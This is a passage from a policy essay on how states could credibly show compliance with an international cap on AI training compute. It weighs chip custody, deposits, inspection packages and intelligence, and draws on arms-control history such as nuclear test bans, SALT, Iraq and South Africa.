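Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as enhanced inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access. Losing market access might harm a cheater by more than three times what it hoped to gain, but extra inspections alone would hardly do so. Aarne and Petrie assume that retaliation would deter states from attacking the monitoring hardware if monitors can detect the attacks.

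But a great power can refuse to accept a punishment. The state could overcome this doubt by depositing money or chips with a third state before the run and getting them back if the result is clean. That would turn the penalty into a reducible cost, the type that worked best in Quek's experiment. The deposit would have to be very large, and the third state would have to be brave enough to keep it.

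**Whistleblower protection.** A law that lets insiders report undeclared training to the agreed channel would make other penalties more effective. If it raised the chance of catching a cheater from 30 to 40 per cent, the smallest effective penalty would fall from about 83 to 63. On its own, though, the law is easy to imitate, because a cheater can pass it and quietly threaten the staff, especially where courts don't restrain the government. A third state could make the promise of protection more believable by guaranteeing informants a reward and a home abroad, but the rival's intelligence service would see the scheme as a recruiting opportunity.

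**Open civilian runs.** An honest state that lets inspectors into civilian training reveals some commercial secrets. A cheater whose secret chips are elsewhere reveals no more than that, so inspection alone doesn't distinguish the two. It still provides useful evidence, because chips under inspection can't secretly contribute to a military run, which leaves the rival fewer chips to worry about. If the secret run started from a company's model, as under the Pentagon's reported plan, inspectors could also confirm how much computing went into that model, which counts toward the total. A state whose civilian and military programmes share methods would have to weigh these benefits against what the inspectors might learn.

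Custody comes closest to meeting the condition, and a deposit large enough to matter would be a good second choice. The other three acts mainly help other evidence work.

### If intentions change

Sceptics are right that no signal reveals the size of a training run. A deposit contains no information about how many operations the chips performed, and even custody sets only an upper limit on that number for the known site. Sceptics also object that a signal shows only what a state intends, and that intentions can change.

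Acts that limit what the state can do are less vulnerable to a change of mind. Suppose the state puts 8,430 chips in custody, trains at 40 per cent utilization for 50 days, then decides to cheat and takes the chips back. With all 20,000 chips at full speed, it would need another 46 days to break the cap. Even if the chips outside custody had secretly run at full speed from the start, it would need 29 more days. The custodian would tell the rival about the withdrawal, giving it at least four weeks to respond. Repealing a law or renouncing a penalty would also warn the rival, but would leave the site just as capable as before.

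Signals about intent can still affect how the rival interprets its technical evidence. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the state is cheating, and its checks would miss a cheater half the time. A clean result would reduce its estimate to 25 per cent. Now suppose the state had first made a large deposit, which 90 per cent of honest states but only 30 per cent of cheaters would make. The deposit alone would reduce the estimate from 40 to 18 per cent, and a clean result would then reduce it to 10. These figures are illustrative, and the behaviour of Yoder and Haynes's players suggests that real governments would revise their views less.

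The rival should not reward the signal with fewer inspections. If it did, a cheater would be less likely to lose its deposit and would gain more from being believed. Cheaters would then also make deposits that only honest states had been willing to make.

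## Whether a rival would accept less than access

The declaring state wants to satisfy its rival without granting access, which would mean letting the rival's people or instruments into the site or handing over records. The rival will compare what it can learn without access with what its own inspectors could find, and consider what it would lose if the state deceived it.

### Three packages for the example site

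Suppose the state in the running example offers one of three packages.

| Package | What it contains | What a cheater could still try |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Commitments to the site's logs, sample checks in the secure evaluation room, and a costly signal such as a large deposit | Leave chips out of the logs, tamper with the room, or train elsewhere |
| Third-state | The sealed package, plus attestation by network taps and inspectors from third states | Fool or bribe the inspectors, defeat the taps, or train elsewhere |
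| Full-access | The third-state package, plus the rival's own inspectors | Outwit the rival's experts, or train elsewhere |

The sealed package relies on logs from the state's own meters, and no outsider has counted the racks. The state could therefore use about 3,570 unlogged chips to train the declared model past the cap without being noticed.

The third-state package supplies the missing count. Strictly speaking, a tap that the rival provides is already a small amount of access.

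The rival's own inspectors could also follow up secret tips that their government would never share with a third state. But the declaring state would have to assume that the inspectors report everything they see to their intelligence service. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, this kind of leak makes arms control rare.

### What a clean result is worth

As an illustration, suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the state is cheating, and each package wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest states. Suppose also that the sealed package catches 40 per cent of cheaters, the third-state package 80 per cent and the full-access package 95 per cent.

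Suppose 300 of 1,000 states in this position cheat. Each package clears 665 of the 700 honest states. The third-state package also clears 60 cheaters, so 60 of its 725 clean results are wrong, and a clean result reduces the rival's suspicion from 30 to 8.3 per cent. The full-access package clears only 15 cheaters, so a clean result reduces suspicion to 2.2 per cent.

Whether that is low enough depends on the stakes. Let *G* be what the rival gains from the agreement if the state is honest, and let being deceived cost it *k* times as much. With a remaining suspicion of *p*, the rival gains on average from accepting the claim when

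(1 − *p*)*G* > *pkG*, that is, when *p* < 1/(1 + *k*)

The rival can accept up to a 9.1 per cent chance of deception if the loss from being deceived is 10 times the gain, and up to 3.2 per cent if the loss is 30 times the gain.

| Package | Cheaters caught | Suspicion after a clean result | Highest *k* at which the rival can accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | 40% | 21.3% | 3.7 |
| Third-state | 80% | 8.3% | 11 |
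| Full-access | 95% | 2.2% | 44 |

On these figures, the third-state package is enough at 10 times the gain but not at 30. Baker and colleagues mention that a verifier might find 90 per cent confidence sufficient, which corresponds to a *k* of 9.

A rival's starting suspicion matters as much as the checks. If it starts at 60 per cent, it would still be 24 per cent after a clean result from the third-state package and 7.3 per cent after one from the full-access package. Some people in Washington start higher. In July, the American defence-policy institute NIPP (2026) published an essay claiming that China wants international limits on AI because it intends to cheat while the United States obeys them. A reader who is 90 per cent sure of this would still have a suspicion of 32 per cent after a clean result from the full-access package.

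A single case cannot show whether a starting figure was reasonable. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who estimates a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky. The usual way to find out is to examine many such judgments together, but there are none for secret training runs under a cap.

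An honest state also has to consider false alarms. Under the third-state package, 240 cheaters and 35 honest states would fail, so about one in eight of the states that failed would be innocent. If the rival's own inspectors had full access but were more suspicious, and wrongly accused 15 per cent of honest states, more than a quarter of the states they failed would be innocent. A state with nothing to hide could still object to those inspectors.

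The table overstates how well the full-access package works, because it assumes that the package detects 95 per cent of every kind of cheating. A sensible cheater would train at a hidden site if detection was least likely there. If the rival has only an even chance of finding that site, the probability of cheating after a clean result is still 18.4 per cent, even with the rival's own inspectors in the declared building. Those inspectors would be much more useful if they were also allowed to visit suspicious buildings elsewhere.

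### What a strong intelligence service adds

The United States and China both have large intelligence services, which will look for cheating whatever the agreement says. Suppose the rival's service independently exposes half of the cheaters that the checks miss and never accuses an honest state. If the third-state package gave a clean result and the service found nothing, suspicion would fall to 4.3 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent without the service. With the sealed package, it would fall to 11.9 per cent. If the service exposed just over 63 per cent of the cheaters that the checks miss, the sealed package would be acceptable at 10 times the gain and the third-state package at 30 times.

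The best case for accepting less than access is that national intelligence can reveal violations. Baker and colleagues observe that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. They also suggest that states with weak intelligence services could rely on other states' stronger ones. A third country might trust the United States and China to watch each other, because each has its own reasons to do so.

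A declaration also gives a strong intelligence service something to test. Suppose a state declares the number of chips at each of 50 sites and understates it at 10 of them. If the rival has secretly established the true number at a random five of the 50, it has a 69 per cent chance of catching at least one lie. The state doesn't know which sites the rival has checked, so the rival's secrecy helps to deter cheating.

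These gains shrink if the service and the checks miss the same things, such as a small, disguised site with a loyal staff. If the service finds only 10 per cent of the cheaters that the checks miss, the suspicion after the third-state package falls from 8.3 to 7.5 per cent, a gain hardly worth having.

Repeating the checks every year has the same weakness. If a cheater ran the same risk of being caught each time, a second clean year would reduce the suspicion from 8.3 to 1.9 per cent. But if a trick that worked once always works, the suspicion rises slightly, to 8.7 per cent, because the second round catches no more cheaters and wrongly fails some of the remaining honest states.

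An experienced service may also be harder to satisfy, because its officers know how to stage a deception and know that a good one looks just like compliance. If they think the third-state package catches 50 per cent of cheaters instead of 80, they will still see an 18.4 per cent chance of cheating after a clean result.

The service may also hold evidence that it can't show to anyone. A government can publish a satellite image, but publishing a report from an agent inside the programme could get the agent killed. The rival might then be certain of a breach but unable to prove it to a panel from third states.

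The dispute over nuclear testing shows how such an accusation can develop. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small, according to CTBTO (2025), the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force. The United States has accused China of testing in secret. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* notes that "zero" and "very low" yield are hard to tell apart, and that states can call an activity an experiment instead of a test, so an argument about definitions can become one about intentions. A compute cap has a numerical limit, but a training run close to it could start the same argument.

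The rival can act on a secret tip without revealing it. Baker and colleagues suggest a focused investigation, such as temporarily taking more random samples from the suspicious area. If the rival asks for this at several sites when its agent reported only one, the state learns little about the source. A series of ambiguous findings could lead to partial penalties, so that a cheater can't build a large violation out of many doubtful ones.

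Another option is for anomalies in computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. A June 2026 article in AMC Insights, a series from Uppsala University in Sweden, proposes this, arguing that states have historically not demanded challenge inspections when the violator had a great power as its patron. The case is stronger when the suspected violator is itself a great power, but a secret site would produce few readings that could trigger an inspection.

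### What analysts and leaders notice

Analysts and political leaders in a rival government may look at different evidence, so the rival may not have the single level of suspicion assumed so far. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examines how each group judges an adversary's intentions, using 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from three cases: the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union as détente collapsed, the Reagan administration's view at the end of the Cold War, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War.

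Leaders often interpreted the evidence through their own theories, expectations and needs. Yarhi-Milo found that they sometimes ignored costly signals and focused more on less costly but more vivid information, meaning information that was personal and emotionally involving. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* gives one-on-one meetings as an example. It also reports that leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations, while intelligence analysts focus on factors such as military capability.

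The declaring state therefore has to convince both analysts and political leaders. Analysts would probably give weight to 8,430 chips in a third state's custody, but a president may care more about how frank the other leader seemed at a summit. A log of 48 million hashed entries is not vivid evidence. One remedy would be to let senior officials watch a joint exercise in which inspectors find a planted violation, so that they see the method work before they have to rely on it.

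The division can also be dangerous. A leader who trusts the other side after a good meeting might accept the sealed package against the analysts' advice, while a leader who distrusts it might reject even the full-access package. The archival evidence strongly supports the claim that each group selects its evidence, but all three cases concern American or British officials, so they don't show whether Chinese leaders and analysts divide in the same way.

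### Access and belief in six earlier cases

| Case | Access the other side had | Did it believe the claim? | Was the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive test ban, 1963 | None; Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven | The two sides never agreed to ban underground tests | Untested |
| SALT agreements, 1972 and 1979 | None; satellites and other remote collection | Largely, with disputes | Largely |
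| INF Treaty, 1987 | Inspectors at missile bases and a production plant until 2001 | Largely, until American accusations in 2014 | Apparently, while inspections lasted |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1975–1992 | None until 1991 | Washington had doubts but didn't know the scale | No |
| Iraq, 2002–2003 | UN inspectors made hundreds of visits | Washington and London did not | Yes, on the main point |
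| South Africa, 1993 | Inspectors saw sites and records and met staff | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone knows |

Whether a rival believes a claim depends on more than access. The SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, gave neither side inspectors. They worked because they limited things that satellites could count, such as missile silos. Now that the New START treaty on long-range weapons has expired, the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes returning to this approach, with remote sensing instead of visits. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that argues for keeping arms control with Russia, says that both countries stayed within New START's numerical limits even while its verification was suspended. A rival might similarly accept a claim about a known site's capacity, but satellites cannot count the operations a chip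 has performed.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a better comparison for claims about use. Moscow had joined the convention banning such weapons, which did not provide for routine inspections. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the story plausible for years. American intelligence suspected a breach, but Western governments could see only the buildings and could not tell what the work inside was for. They learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

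Iraq shows the opposite failure. Its government said in 2002 that it had no banned weapons, and inspectors who searched for almost four months found no stockpiles. If a government is 90 per cent sure that a rival has well-hidden weapons, and thinks inspectors would find them only half the time, a search that finds nothing lowers its confidence only to 82 per cent. More access of the same kind would hardly have helped, and reports that earlier inspection teams had been used for spying had made both sides warier.

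South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before disclosing them in 1993. It then let the IAEA examine its sites and production records. The weapons programme was over and the government was negotiating an end to apartheid, so it had little to lose by being open, and openness fit its other policies. A state whose secret programme is still running can't do the same, but it could offer more access to old records once a model is out of service.

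These cases are a poor sample for estimating how often less than access will be enough. Undetected cheating would appear in the table as honesty, and states mostly sign agreements they already expect to be able to verify. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a case study for AI, draws mainly on a textbook and treaty texts, so it probably underrepresents failed negotiations, which leave no treaty.

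A September article in AMC Insights (2026) found that states concluded no new agreements with verified compliance in the 2000s, after a much more productive period. It attributes the earlier success to mutual trust at a time when both sides felt highly vulnerable, and says those conditions no longer hold. If so, the successes of the INF Treaty and South Africa may owe more to the conditions around 1990 than to inspection.

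Another article, in AMC Insights (2026), compares treaties and concludes that whether verification can work when cheating is most likely depends greatly on the depth of access. For AI, however, it argues that using more compliance mechanisms is more feasible than making inspections more intrusive. This favours the third-state package on political grounds and the full-access package on effectiveness.

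### How better monitoring can prevent agreement

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that better technology does not always make the choice easier, even when it lets the rival learn more without entering the building, because the trade-off between transparency and security remains. Daley argues that with AI the familiar problems of verification interact, so that solving one can make another worse.

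The example site could go through the cycle like this:

1. The state releases a monthly total of the site's energy use.
2. The rival gets better AI tools and uses the totals, together with satellite images and job advertisements, to work out the programme's schedule.
3. The state finds out, and from then on releases only an annual total.
4. The site could break the cap in 58 days at full speed, so the rival might now learn of a violation ten months late.
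5. Critics in the rival's capital say that the agreement can't be verified, and demand inspectors at the site.
6. The state, which is already worried about spying, refuses.

Both sides end up with better technology and less chance of an agreement. Daley points out that if a system detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model, the rival learns about the run but gets no advance warning.

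Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is monitoring that separates the answer about compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore anything else they see would not be enough.

Some of the three packages meet this test better than others. The state can recompute the hashes that leave a tap, and the evaluation room is designed to release only a verdict, but nobody can check what an inspector remembers. The third-state package limits this problem by keeping inspectors' notes at the site and restricting their report to one of three agreed findings. Under the full-access package, the rival learns whatever its inspectors remember. Baker and colleagues consider AI auditors, whose memory the two sides could wipe after an inspection, but say it is unclear when they will be reliable enough.

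Daley says it is still conjecture that the monitoring of large AI clusters can be made filterable against a state. Recent work on minimal disclosure has measured and reduced leaks in six narrow tasks, which is far from protecting a data centre against a hostile state. No filter can stop the rival from combining the verdict with what its spies already know.

### Who decides what is enough

Even a perfect measurement of the remaining uncertainty would not settle whether the rival should accept it. Gallagher (1999), in *The politics of verification*, followed the American debates over nuclear test bans from Eisenhower to Clinton and found that the dominant assumptions about verification in US policy shaped domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement. Daley draws the lesson that technical evidence limits the plausible range, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk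 to tolerate.

The test-ban talks support this view. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), experts in Geneva in 1958 discussed a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts. It would have identified 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, and inspectors would have had to investigate the rest. Soviet experts expected about 20 unidentified events a year, and American experts about 100.

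By early 1963 the two governments were arguing over whether to allow three inspections or seven. If inspectors chose events at random, three visits would give each of 20 suspicious events a 15 per cent chance of being inspected, and seven visits would give each of 100 a 7 per cent chance. On the old American estimate, even the seven inspections Washington wanted would have left most suspicious events uninspected. The comparison is rough, because seismology had improved by then and inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious events first. But the difference between three and seven was clearly smaller than the uncertainty about the number of events. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

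Technical claims could also serve a political purpose. After the first fully contained underground test, in 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected it from no more than 400 kilometres away. Scientists protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres. A few years later, opponents of a test ban stressed that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Daley notes that the technique was real but its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could choose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest.

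Under a compute cap, the same argument could be about *k*. Nobody can measure how much a secret model would harm the rival, so an opponent of the agreement can say 30 where a supporter says 10. That change alone would make the third-state package unacceptable, without any new evidence about the site. Opponents could also keep proposing new ways to cheat, such as training spread across hundreds of small clusters, and treat each one as proof that verification is impossible. Some of these objections will be right, and it will be hard to tell which.

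Daley would therefore test such doubts under rules that both sides agree on in advance, with disclosed funding, independent replication and stated margins of error. For sensitive methods, a panel that both sides trust could publish the conclusions but keep the details secret, so that potential cheaters can't learn from them. Politics would still play a part, but opponents would at least have to argue against a measured detection rate.

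### Testing together before negotiating

From 1982 to 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union renegotiated how to verify two nuclear testing agreements that both had observed but neither had ratified. In *The politics of verification*, Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) report that this joint technical work produced new procedures and changed attitudes about Soviet compliance, but that technical arguments were also misused for political ends.

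The longest experiment of this kind began in July 1976, when a disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members, mostly seismologists, came from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries, and a Chinese expert had attended by 1986. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) says there was little or no political appetite for a comprehensive test ban when the group started. The group had a political mandate to design a monitoring system, but its research did not depend on the state of negotiations.

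Console, a member of the group, describes the three worldwide trials it ran. In 1984 stations exchanged short summaries of the signals they had detected. In 1991 they also exchanged full recordings, and experimental centres in Moscow, Arlington, Stockholm and Canberra analysed the data. In the third trial, from 1995 to 2000, the group ran a prototype of the final data centre, and more than 50 countries took part. The organisation that prepares for the test-ban treaty then took over the system.

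Earthquakes made this possible by giving the experts a constant supply of signals that no state kept secret. Civilian training runs could serve the same purpose for AI. American and Chinese engineers could install taps on an unclassified cluster, train an open model, let each side try to hide extra work in the run, and count how often the checks found it. After a few hundred attempts, they could replace the 80 per cent assumed in the belief update with a measured rate.

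The comparison has limits. A seismometer works from another country, whereas a tap has to go inside the building, so a successful trial on a civilian cluster would not make a state willing to allow the equipment into a military one. Each side would also be tempted to withhold the best tricks it discovered so it could use them later. And the group took two decades, which Daley considers far too slow for AI. He proposes short, repeated cycles that could begin as unofficial or parallel national exercises.

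Scher and Thiergart say that most of the verification methods they reviewed need years of research, but that more physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. A rival that had to decide today would therefore have good reason to insist on more access. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks a serious effort could change this within a few years.

Even then, shared technical evidence may not be enough to bring a treaty into force. Negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 with a verification system that experts from both sides had helped to build. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and in 2025 governments were still holding conferences on how to bring it into force.
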